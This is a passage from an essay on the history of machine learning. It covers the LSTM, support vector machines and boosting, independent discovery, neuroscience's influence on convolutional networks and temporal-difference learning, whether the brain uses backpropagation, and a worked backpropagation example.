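Byrnes and Sutskever are making forecasts, so evidence that ideas can get ahead of data and compute has to come from methods that one or two people worked out on paper. The LSTM is a good example. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes a summary of what it has read on to the next step. By the late 1980s researchers had found that such networks were hard to train when the answer depended on something much earlier in the sequence. Sepp Hochreiter explained why in his 1991 diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, which he wrote as a student in Munich under Jürgen Schmidhuber's supervision.

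Suppose a network makes a mistake at step 100 because it has forgotten something from the start. To correct the weights, backpropagation has to carry the error signal back through all 100 steps. In the simplest case, a single unit feeds its output back to itself through a connection of weight w, and each step back multiplies the signal by w × f′(a), where f′(a) is the slope of the unit's curve f at its current input a. If that factor is 0.9, the signal after 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003 of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing about the start of the sequence. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. The units of the time usually had an S-shaped curve whose slope was never more than 0.25, so with a weight of 1 the signal fell below a millionth of its original size after ten steps. Hochreiter wrote in a later paper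 in English that recurrent networks can in principle store the information, but training takes far too long.

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) derives a remedy from this calculation. For the signal to keep its size, w × f′(a) must equal 1 at every step. This holds for every input only if f is a straight line with slope 1/w, and the simplest choice is w = 1 and f(a) = a. The unit then keeps its value and adds any new input to it. An error signal can travel back through 1,000 steps of such a unit unchanged, because each step multiplies it by 1.

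On its own, a unit like this makes a poor memory, because it takes in irrelevant inputs along with important ones and keeps sending its contents to the rest of the network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added two gates, which are small units with outputs between 0 and 1. The value in memory at step t became c(t) = c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t), where g is the new information and i is the input gate. When i is near 0, new information barely changes the memory. An output gate similarly controls when the rest of the network can read the memory. The network learns from examples when to open and close both gates.

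They tested the design on artificial sequences, which a computer can generate without any data collection, and it learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. One of the shorter tests was the embedded Reber grammar, a set of rules for strings of letters in which a letter near the start determines one near the end. According to *Long Short-Term Memory*, a set of university notes with the same title as the paper, the LSTM always learned the grammar, usually after about 10,000 strings. An older method learned it only some of the time, after about 100,000 strings. The LSTMs in this test had fewer than 300 weights. At around ten operations per weight for each letter, training took about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what the record-setting systems of 2009 used.

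LSTMs won several contests for reading connected handwriting in 2009, 18 years after Hochreiter's thesis, and Google rebuilt its translation service around them in 2016, 25 years after the thesis. Google's version used enormous amounts of translated text and the latest chips. So data and compute determined when the LSTM became useful in practice, but inventing and demonstrating it took hardly any of either. The invention did draw on experiments, because Hochreiter was explaining failures that people had seen in them.

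### Support vector machines and boosting

Two other methods began with questions in mathematics. In the 1960s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, asked when a rule that fits its training examples will also work on new ones. They found that this depends on how flexible the family of possible rules is. For example, a straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, as long as the points aren't in a row, but it can't do this for every grouping of four. Some families are so flexible that they can fit any labels, so a good fit to the training examples doesn't show that the rule will work on new ones.

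This led to a preference for the line that leaves the widest empty gap between the two groups. In 1963, Vapnik and a colleague published an early version of a method for finding this line. If each example x has a label y of +1 or −1, the method finds the smallest weights w for which y × (w·x + b) is at least 1 for every example. Here w·x is the sum of each weight times its input, and b is a constant. The gap is 2 divided by the length of w, so the smallest weights give the widest gap.

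Straight lines are too simple for reading handwriting. A 16-by-16 image has 256 pixels, and a program that also used every product of three pixels would have to handle about 2.8 million numbers. It can compare two images on all these products without calculating each one, by multiplying the images pixel by pixel, adding up the 256 results and cubing the total. Other researchers at Vapnik's institute described this shortcut, now called a kernel, in 1964. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik combined it with the widest gap in 1992, at Bell Labs in the United States, to create the support vector machine.

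Corinna Cortes and Vapnik reported in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995) that a support vector machine misread a little over 4 percent of the post office's digits. This was a smaller share than LeCun's network of 1989 misread, although nothing about how pictures work was built into the machine. By 1998 Thorsten Joachims had shown that support vector machines sorted news stories by topic better than the alternatives, using fewer than 10,000 training stories. So it took only about six years from 1992 to get these results. The 28-year delay before 1992 is harder to explain. Slow computers surely played some part, but comparing every pair in a test with 600 digits would have taken about 46 million multiplications, which a large computer of 1964 could have done in minutes. It seems more likely that nobody had thought of combining the two ideas.

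Boosting began in 1988, when Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether any method that always finds rules slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that is as accurate as you like. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. In 1995 he and Yoav Freund introduced a practical version called AdaBoost. It trains a weak rule, gives more weight to the examples that rule got wrong, trains another rule, and so on. It then combines all the rules by a vote in which the better rules' votes count for more.

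If every rule beats guessing by at least γ, the share of training examples that the vote gets wrong after T rounds is at most e^(−2γ²T). If the rules are right 60 percent of the time, γ is 0.1 and the limit after 346 rounds is just under 0.001, which means no errors on 1,000 training examples. The formula gives no guarantee for new examples, so Freund and Schapire ran experiments on 27 public datasets, most of them small. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used boosting to build a program that found faces in 15 pictures a second on an ordinary PC, after training on about 5,000 faces.

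| Method | Question it came from | Data in early tests | First clear payoff | Years from working method to payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1995) | Why do recurrent networks forget? | Computer-generated sequences | Handwriting contests, 2009 | 14 |
| Support vector machine (1992) | When does a rule that fits old examples work on new ones? | About 7,300 digits | Sorting news stories, 1998 | 6 |
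| AdaBoost (1995) | Can weak rules add up to a strong one? | 27 public datasets | Finding faces, 2001 | 6 |

These cases count against the view that machine learning could progress only as fast as its hardware. Two of the three methods were useful within a few years, on modest machines. But neither produced the 2012 leap in image recognition. A support vector machine with a kernel compares training examples in pairs, which means about 27 million pairs for 7,300 digits and would have meant 720 billion for AlexNet's 1.2 million photographs. The support vector machines that won the ImageNet contest before AlexNet didn't use kernels and relied on hand-designed features. AlexNet beat them by using far more compute to learn its own features, as Sutton would have predicted.

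### Did it have to be those few people?

Even if ideas set the pace, the field may not have depended on the particular people who had them. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both discovered natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas argued that a society always has some able people, and that an invention comes once the earlier inventions it builds on exist.

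In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton suspected that many discoveries credited to one scientist had nearly been made by others, who gave up when they saw the result in print. But he still thought genius mattered. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists, some 30 in all, also made independently. According to Merton, other people would have made each of Kelvin's discoveries without him, but it would have taken many people to make them all.

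If several people find something independently, the field needed someone to find it but not any particular one of them. The first finder can have sped up the field by no more than the time until the second. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published much the same explanation of shrinking error signals as Hochreiter, apparently without having seen his thesis. Without Hochreiter, the field would have had the explanation at most about three years later. Several people also found backpropagation independently. The LSTM's design has no known second inventor, so we can't say how long the field would have waited for it.

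The lists of Ogburn, Thomas and Merton can't show that discoveries in general are inevitable, because they leave out every discovery with a single finder and every idea that nobody found. The psychologist Dean Simonton later compared such lists with what chance would produce. If many researchers each have a small chance of hitting on an idea, the number of finders per idea should follow the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. With an average of m finders per idea, the ratio of ideas found three times to ideas found twice should be m/3. Merton counted 51 triple and 179 double discoveries, so m would be about 0.85. At that rate, 21 percent of ideas would have two or more finders, 36 percent would have one, and 43 percent would have none.

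So researchers could have missed a large share of the ideas within their reach, even with a long list of multiple discoveries. One example may be combining the widest gap with the kernel, which apparently nobody did until 1992, although people at one institute had published the two ideas within about a year of each other. The model is too simple, however. It predicts fewer than one idea with six or more finders, but Merton counted 11, so some ideas must have been much easier to find than others.

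Byrnes's forecast depends on which kind of idea the brain's learning method is. Thousands of people are already looking for it, so a second group would probably find it soon after the first. But Bengio's group came three years after Hochreiter, and Byrnes allows at most two years between a program nobody notices and superintelligence.

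## The case that the brain shows the way

Byrnes uses the cortex as proof that a better learning method exists. Other researchers go further and say that studying the brain is a good way to find such methods, because it has worked before. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues made the best-known version of this case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017). They start from the premise that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work, so they recommend a close look at the one that we know does.

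They expect this to help in two ways. A discovery about the brain may suggest a method that no engineer has thought of. Or neuroscientists may find that the brain uses a method that engineers have tried without much success, which would be a reason to keep working on it. They don't want engineers to copy neurons in detail, and they write that for an engineer "what works is ultimately all that matters". In *AI and Neuroscience*, a blog post about the paper, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) also credit recent progress to new statistical methods and faster computers. They therefore claim that neuroscience contributed to past progress, but not that it was enough.

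*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) makes a bolder claim, calling neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. NeuroAI is its term for research that joins the two fields. The 27 authors include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, so some of the people who built deep learning endorse this account of its history. The article is also a request for public money, and it gives the history in two paragraphs.

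### What supporters credit to neuroscience

The list starts with the neural network, which McCulloch and Pitts proposed in 1943 as a simplified model of nerve cells. Hassabis et al. and Zador et al. both add convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Hassabis et al. also give more recent examples, two of them from DeepMind.

One example is the program that learned to play Atari games. It stored moments from past games and later trained on them again in mixed order, a technique called experience replay. This has been compared with a theory of how the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, works with the cortex. In this theory, the hippocampus records an event after a single exposure and replays it during sleep or rest, so that the cortex can learn from it gradually.

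The other example concerns forgetting. A network that learns task A and then task B usually gets much worse at A, because the training for B overwrites the weights that A needed. Neuroscientists found that when mice learn something, some of the connections between their neurons grow larger and stay that way for months, even while the animals learn other things. When experimenters shrank these connections again, the mice forgot the task. DeepMind's method, elastic weight consolidation, similarly protects the weights that matter most for the old task. While learning B, the program minimises

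error on B + ½λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²

where wᵢ\* is the value of weight i after learning A, Fᵢ measures how much A depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly the program protects old knowledge. The second term acts like a set of springs that pull each important weight back towards its old value.

Hassabis and colleagues hope that neuroscience will help programs understand physical objects, learn from a few examples, apply old knowledge to new tasks and plan by imagining what might happen. They admit that neuroscientists don't know how people do some of these things, such as using what they learned in one area to reason in a very different one.

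Zador and colleagues think that AI should first match animals. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal passes if observers can't tell its behaviour from that of a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam. Researchers would begin with worms and flies and go on to fish, rodents and primates. They argue that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older abilities to perceive and move, so the last step to human intelligence should be fairly small. But language models learned to hold a conversation before any robot could build a nest, so AI has not followed evolution's order. Zador and colleagues reply that, as of 2022, these models still struggled with cause and effect and physical common sense.

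They also hope to save energy. Training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a human brain, which uses about 20 watts, for some 5,700 years. This comparison slightly overstates the brain's advantage because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. Neurons save energy partly by firing rarely, and Zador and colleagues would like chips to work the same way. But guidance from the brain would not replace compute even on their account, since they expect computing power to be one of the biggest technical obstacles to their own programme and ask for a large shared computing facility.

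### From the cat's visual cortex to the convolutional network

Convolutional networks are the best example of guidance from the brain. Hubel and Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals patterns of light. In 1959 they described cells that they later called simple cells. Each responded to light in a limited part of the cat's view, its receptive field. Light in one region of the field made the cell fire, and light in a neighbouring region suppressed its firing, so the cell responded best to a bar or edge at a particular angle and place. In 1962 they described complex cells, which responded to a bar at a particular angle anywhere in a somewhat larger area. They suggested that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places.

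Fukushima turned this account into a program. His Neocognitron alternates layers of "S-cells", named after the simple cells, and "C-cells", named after the complex ones. Each S-cell detects a small pattern in one place. A C-cell responds if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells detects its pattern. Repeating these layers lets the later ones recognise large patterns mostly regardless of their exact position.

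The operation in the S-layers is a convolution. Suppose a detector has 3 by 3 weights, and each row of weights is −1, 0, 1. The program places the detector over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the nine results. It then moves the detector along by one pixel and does the same again. If x is the brightness of a pixel and w a weight, the total at position (i, j) is

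y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b)

where a and b run over the rows and columns of the patch. Take a picture that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right. The total is 0 wherever the patch is all black or all white, and 3 at the two positions where it straddles the boundary. The detector has found a vertical edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the 3s move with it.

The C-layers do what engineers now call pooling. They replace each block of neighbouring totals with a single number, usually the average or the largest of them. Suppose one row of totals reads 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Taking the largest number in each block of four gives 3, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, and pooling still gives 3, 0, so the next layer gets the same input. Moving the edge another pixel to the right would change the result to 3, 3, so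 pooling makes the network tolerant only of small shifts.

Convolution also greatly reduces the number of weights. A group of 64 units in LeCun's digit reader needed 25 weights, but would have needed 16,384 if each unit had been connected to the whole image with its own weights.

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman (2024) accepts that studies of vision inspired convolutional networks, but points out that their shared weights contradict what Hubel and Wiesel saw. Sharing weights treats the detectors in a layer as exact copies of each other in different places. The receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 differed in shape and ranged in width from 4 to 10 degrees of the cat's view. In 1974 they also reported that receptive fields in monkeys grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

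| Part of the network | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Each unit sees only a small patch | Simple cells |
| All copies of a detector share the same weights | Engineering, since the cat's cells vary |
| Pooling over neighbouring positions | Hubel and Wiesel's explanation of complex cells |
| Many alternating layers | Fukushima, who extended their explanation |
| Backpropagation to set the weights | Mathematics and engineering |

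Gershman notes that the unrealistic part, weight sharing, was very useful because it reduces the number of weights. We can't tell from the digit reader how much the small patches and the shared weights each contributed, because the ordinary network that LeCun's team compared it with had neither. The lack of either could explain that network's extra errors. One could also defend Fukushima by saying that the cat does have cells for the same angle all over its field of view, and that he only simplified them into exact copies.

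Fukushima started from Hubel and Wiesel's work when he designed a network with shared weights, so findings about the brain did guide the first network of this kind. LeCun and colleagues credited the technique to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who used it years later, in 1986, to teach a network to tell a T from a C wherever the letter appeared. An engineer could justify sharing weights without knowing about the brain, since a T is still a T if it moves to the left. We can't tell whether people would have found the design without the findings about the brain.

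Zador and colleagues note that decades passed between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and the use of convolutional networks in modern machine learning. They suggest this was because too few people knew both neuroscience and machine learning. That could explain the 17 years from the 1962 paper to the Neocognitron, but not the next 33 years, up to AlexNet, because Fukushima had already applied the idea to artificial neural networks. A lack of data and compute better explains most of those 33 years.

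### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning drew more on psychology. Its main difficulty is that a reward often comes long after the actions that earned it. A backgammon program that gets a reward only at the end of a game can't easily determine which moves were good. Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with this by training the program on changes in its own predictions. If the program predicts a loss and one move later predicts a win, its earlier estimate of its chances was probably too low, and it can correct that estimate without waiting for the end of the game.

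Let V(s) be the reward the program expects from situation s onwards. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives reward r, the prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program then adds a small fraction of δ to V(s).

The formula explains second-order conditioning, a puzzling behavior in animals. A dog that has often heard a bell before being fed comes to respond to the bell. If the experimenter then shows the dog a light before the bell, without any food, the dog begins to respond to the light as well. A method that learned only from food would give the light no value, because food has never followed it. In TD learning, the bell already has a value of, say, 1. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, moving from the light to the bell gives δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the light gains some value. If the food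 never comes back, the bell loses its value, and eventually the light does too.

Richard Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, developed TD learning with Andrew Barto in work on how animals learn. Hassabis and colleagues call its development "inextricably intertwined" with experiments on conditioning. Gershman thinks the influence was weaker. Sutton and Barto published a major paper on conditioning in 1981 and a chapter on it in 1990, using largely the same animal data. Only the chapter used TD learning, which Sutton had set out in 1988. Gershman argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, TD learning should have appeared in the 1981 paper. It came later, once they had worked out the engineering problem.

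This argument shows that the animal data weren't sufficient, or at least not quickly. They could still have helped by giving Sutton and Barto a puzzle to work on, but they probably weren't necessary either. Sutton noted in 1988 that Arthur Samuel had used a form of the same idea in a draughts program he described in 1959. The program adjusted its score for a position to bring it closer to the score it gave after looking several moves ahead.

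The influence later went the other way. Wolfram Schultz had been recording from monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. When a monkey unexpectedly got some juice, these neurons fired in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

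Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that δ behaves this way. If the juice is worth 1, an unexpected drink gives δ = 1 − 0 = 1, and so does an unexpected signal that a drink is coming. A drink that the monkey fully expects gives 1 − 1 = 0, and an expected drink that doesn't come gives 0 − 1 = −1. Neuroscientists had the recordings before they could explain them well, and the explanation came from an algorithm.

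Whether TD learning counts as a success for neuroscience depends partly on how neuroscience is defined. The inventors of TD learning drew mainly on the behaviour of animals. Hassabis and colleagues define neuroscience to include psychology, and therefore all the experiments on conditioning. Gershman observes that biology in the narrower sense played very little role, because the discoveries about dopamine came later.

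### The case against

More generally, Gershman doubts that anyone can discover the principles of intelligence from recordings of neurons without already knowing what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists have often taken that knowledge from other fields, such as theories of efficient coding from Claude Shannon's work on communication and models of memory from statistical physics. Gershman also doesn't see how engineers could choose which details of the brain to copy without already having a theory of the computation. Zador and colleagues call this choice the greatest challenge for NeuroAI, though they think training people in both fields will help solve it.

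A second objection is that the Transformer, the most important recent design, owes little to the brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* grants that AI took several ideas from neuroscience, including convolution and storing knowledge in the strengths of connections. Ten years ago, recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward as a brain does, seemed the natural choice for language. The Transformer then replaced them. It has no internal mechanism for tracking time, and it keeps track of word order by attaching a position to each word. Its attention operation multiplies the activities of units by each other, which would be difficult for neurons to do. According to the essay, this operation has little in common with what most neuroscientists call attention, though Zador and colleagues describe it as loosely inspired by the brain. The section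 after next covers the operation's origin.

Defenders of NeuroAI see some of these differences as weaknesses. Zador and colleagues suggest that brains save energy by using recurrent circuits, and that engineers avoid these circuits because they can't yet train them efficiently. The Transmitter essay also says that Transformers use too much energy and that researchers are returning to recurrent designs for this reason. But it says the new designs aren't much like the brain either, because digital computers can easily perform operations that neurons can't. As Hooker would expect, some ideas suit the hardware better than others, and those ideas need not be biological. Gershman once suggested that a new Harvard institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence should limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, to force its members to learn from the brain, but the institute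 didn't take up his suggestion.

The oldest comparison in this argument is between AI and flight. In an influential textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that the quest for artificial flight succeeded once people stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People*, a talk from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, presents this as a standard argument against learning from the brain. Zador and colleagues reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. They add that aircraft designers never set out to match birds, whereas many AI researchers do want to match people. Anyone who wanted a machine that could fly through a dense forest and land gently on a branch would benefit from studying birds. This is a good reason to study animals when building robots that move like them, but a weaker one when building a program that proves theorems,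 since evolution had little chance to improve brains for that.

Citation counts give some idea of how much AI researchers still read about minds and brains. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) used records going back to 1950 and found a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". Modern AI papers, they report, cite mathematics and computer science most strongly. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) examined 3.1 million citations in about 77,000 papers on language processing. About 82 percent of the citations went to computer science and 2.6 percent to psychology. Computer science's share rose from about 54 percent in 1990 to 83 percent in 2020. Psychology's share of the remaining citations grew, which Wahle and colleagues attribute to applications that deal with emotion and behaviour.

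These figures are only rough evidence about neuroscience, which has no category of its own among the 23 fields that Wahle and colleagues used. Citations also miss older influences, because someone who uses a convolutional network today will cite LeCun or AlexNet and not the cat experiments. Hassabis and colleagues say that AI researchers sometimes borrow without acknowledgement. But if many new ideas were arriving from neuroscience, some should show up in the references, and NeuroAI's supporters say that few are arriving. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, January 2026) still described neuroscience and AI as only loosely connected.

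The two sides disagree less about the past than their slogans suggest. Hassabis and colleagues concede that neuroscience has rarely provided a finished solution, and say that it has more often raised questions and given first leads. In the conversation *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou similarly says that neuroscience can suggest what to attempt, but that the methods usually have to come from mathematics and engineering. Convolutional networks fit this description well. The two sides still disagree about how much a first lead is worth and whether engineers would soon have found it anyway.

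### Does the brain use backpropagation?

Nearly all of today's networks learn by backpropagation, so if the brain did too, the two would have their most important method in common. To see why many neuroscientists have doubted it, consider a unit j in the middle of a network that sends its output to several later units k through weights wₖⱼ. Backpropagation calculates its error signal as

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) × Σ wₖⱼδₖ

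where f′(aⱼ) is again the slope of the unit's curve at its current input, and the δₖ are the error signals of the later units. A unit therefore has to receive error signals from further along, each multiplied by the strength of the connection that leads there.

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later studied the brain, objected to backpropagation as a model of how the brain learns in *The Recent Excitement about Neural Networks* (1989). It would require information to travel rapidly backwards along neurons' fibres, which he thought highly unlikely. He also objected that a unit in an artificial neural network can excite some units and inhibit others, while a neuron in the cortex generally does only one of the two.

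The brain might avoid the first problem by sending errors back along separate fibres. Those fibres would need the same strengths as the forward ones, and Hassabis and colleagues note that mammalian brains don't have matched connections of this kind. In 2016, however, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that an exact match is unnecessary, at least in small networks. A network can learn even if its return connections have fixed random strengths, because the forward connections adjust during training until the scrambled error signals become useful. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, published by Sergey Bartunov and colleagues in 2018, tested this and similar methods and found that they did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

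Another objection is that a connection in the brain seems to change mainly according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, so it has no obvious way to receive information about an error many layers away. *Backpropagation and the Brain* (Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues, 2020) suggested that feedback from later areas might nudge a neuron's activity towards a better value, and that the size of the nudge could serve as the error signal. If a neuron first responds at a level of 0.6 and feedback raises it to 0.7, the difference of 0.1 is present in the neuron itself, and its connections could use it to grow stronger. The paper offered this as a hypothesis about how the cortex might approximate backpropagation, since nobody had shown that it does.

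Valerio Francioni and colleagues tested part of this idea in mice, in an experiment they first released in 2023. They linked the activity of a handful of neurons in each mouse's cortex to a picture of stripes on a screen. Activity in one group of neurons turned the stripes towards a target, and activity in the other turned them away. The mouse got a reward when the stripes reached the target. The researchers recorded from the neurons' cell bodies and from the distant branches where feedback arrives. The difference in activity between the cell bodies and the branches carried information about errors and rewards, with opposite signs in the two groups. Each neuron therefore seemed to get feedback suited to its own role in the task, rather than the same signal of success or failure sent to the whole brain.

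Backpropagation also gives every unit its own error signal, but so do several other methods. The experiment doesn't show that the brain calculates these signals by passing errors back layer by layer, which is the defining feature of backpropagation.

Other evidence suggests that neurons learn in a more varied way. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct Synaptic Plasticity Rules Operate Across Dendritic Compartments in Vivo During Learning*, watched individual connections in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Connections on the upper branches of a neuron tended to grow stronger if their neighbours were active at the same time, while those on the lower branches grew stronger if they were active when the neuron itself fired. Backpropagation applies one formula to all the weights, but these neurons used at least two rules. Both rules are local,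 as the critics would expect, but together they could approximate what backpropagation does. Crick's objections therefore rule out a literal copy of the algorithm in the brain, but whether the brain does something close to it is still an open question.

### Guidance and later likeness

Proof that the brain uses backpropagation would not show that neuroscience led anyone to discover it. Linnainmaa published the efficient method in 1970 without mentioning neural networks, decades before anyone looked for signs of it in mice. Beliefs about how real neurons behave may have delayed its use in neural networks.

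The same caution applies to other resemblances. *Brain-AI convergence* lists features that AI shares with the brain. According to the paper, two of them, including a layered form of attention, appear only in Transformers and the neocortex. Engineers could have arrived at these features without looking at the brain, because similar problems often have similar solutions, just as birds and bats evolved wings independently. The brain is also so complicated, and the theories about it so numerous, that someone looking for a match to a successful program will probably find one.

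To show that the brain guided a design, we need a finding that came before the design and some sign that the designer used it. Fukushima's Neocognitron meets this standard, but some of the other examples on Hassabis's list do less well. Hassabis and colleagues see close parallels between the LSTM and earlier networks inspired by neuroscience, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber derived its central unit from a calculation about shrinking error signals. Experience replay falls short more clearly, because Long-Ji Lin introduced it for reinforcement learning in 1992, three years before the theory of the hippocampus and cortex that Hassabis and colleagues cite. The Atari program's version may well have drawn on theories of the hippocampus, as they say.

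Sources differ on where dropout came from. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the randomness with which neurons fire, and the Transmitter essay lists it beside the failure of connections to pass on a signal. In their full paper on dropout in 2014, Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues took one motivation from evolutionary biology rather than the study of brains. It was a theory about why sexual reproduction evolved, in which the mixing of genes means that each gene has to be useful in many combinations. Similarly, a unit that may lose its neighbours at any training step has to be useful alongside many different sets of units.

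Finding that an existing method resembles the brain can still help researchers choose what to work on next. Gershman recommends looking for methods that engineers proposed and neuroscientists later found evidence of in the brain. He regards such evidence as a good clue, though not a reliable one, that a method is on the right track for building humanlike intelligence. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a strict standard for comparing models with brains. A model of the brain should behave like a person or animal, and its internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than two brains differ from each other.

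Neuroscientists are also borrowing from engineers. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) urges neuroscientists to study whether the principles behind generative AI also operate in the brain. Gershman says algorithms designed for engineering problems have often turned out to be good models of what the brain does. If he is right, we should expect many similarities between AI and the brain even where engineers took nothing from neuroscience.

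## How backpropagation was found

Between about 1960 and 1982, engineers working on rocket steering, a Finnish student studying rounding errors, and two researchers trying to understand the mind independently worked out backpropagation. The mathematics is first-year calculus, but the people who built the first learning machines around 1960 badly wanted such a method and didn't find it. They missed it more because of their beliefs about neurons than because their computers were slow.

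### One update by hand

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) and one output. The hidden unit multiplies the input x by a weight w to get a total, a = wx, then outputs h = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). This S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The network's output is y = vh, where v is a second weight. Suppose x is 2, the right answer t is 1, and the weights start at w = 0 and v = 0.4.

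Running the network forwards gives a = 0, h = 0.5 and y = 0.2. The error, ½(y − t)², is 0.32.

The backward pass computes how fast the error changes as each of these numbers increases, starting at the output and working back towards the input.

| Number | Calculation | Rate of change of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Output y | y − t | −0.8 |
| Second weight v | −0.8 × h | −0.4 |
| Hidden unit's output h | −0.8 × v | −0.32 |
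| Hidden unit's total a | −0.32 × slope of the sigmoid | −0.08 |
| First weight w | −0.08 × x | −0.16 |

The slope of the sigmoid is h(1 − h), which is 0.25 here. The error's rate of change with respect to each weight is negative, so raising the weights reduces the error. With a step size of 0.5, v rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and w rises from 0 to 0.08. The network now outputs about 0.324, and the error has dropped to 0.229.

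Every row after the first multiplies a rate from higher up the table by one more number. This is the chain rule, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. In a larger network, the program also adds up, for each hidden unit, the signals from all the later units it feeds.

### Why it saves so much calculation

A simpler way to get these rates is to change a weight slightly and run the network again. When w rises from 0 to 0.01, the error falls from 0.32 to about 0.3184. Dividing the change in error, −0.0016, by 0.01 gives a rate of −0.16, as in the table. This method takes no calculus, but it needs a separate forward pass for every weight.

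NETtalk, a network that Terry Sejnowski trained in the mid-1980s to turn written English into speech sounds, had 18,629 weights. Nudging each weight in turn to see how the error changes would take 18,630 forward passes per example, including one with no nudge. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass does one multiplication per weight, and the backward pass does about two, one to carry the error signal back along the connection and one to find how fast the error changes with that weight. Backpropagation therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, roughly 6,000 times less than nudging.

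In 1986 this difference in speed determined whether training a large network was feasible. Geoffrey Hinton recalls in *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, a video for an online course, that his computer at the time did fewer than 100,000 operations a second. At 100,000 operations a second, a network of NETtalk's size would have needed about two hours per example with nudging and about one second with backpropagation.

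The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes backpropagation as essentially one case of the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, a general technique for finding rates of change for computer programs. According to *Automatic Differentiation by Overloading*, this technique can find all of a program's rates of change in a small multiple of its ordinary running time, so the saving isn't limited to neural networks.

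### Neurons that fire or stay silent

The artificial neuron that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If it has two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 2 makes it fire only when both inputs are on, and a threshold of 1 makes it fire when either is on. McCulloch and Pitts based this design on the "all-or-none" firing of real neurons. It let them describe networks of neurons using logic, but a person still had to choose the weights.

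Rosenblatt's perceptron could learn some of its weights. His Mark I machine received pictures through a 20 by 20 grid of light sensors. Fixed random wiring connected the sensors to a middle layer of units, and the machine learned only the weights between that layer and the output. According to *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023), later writers have described Rosenblatt's network as a single neuron, although it had 1,000.

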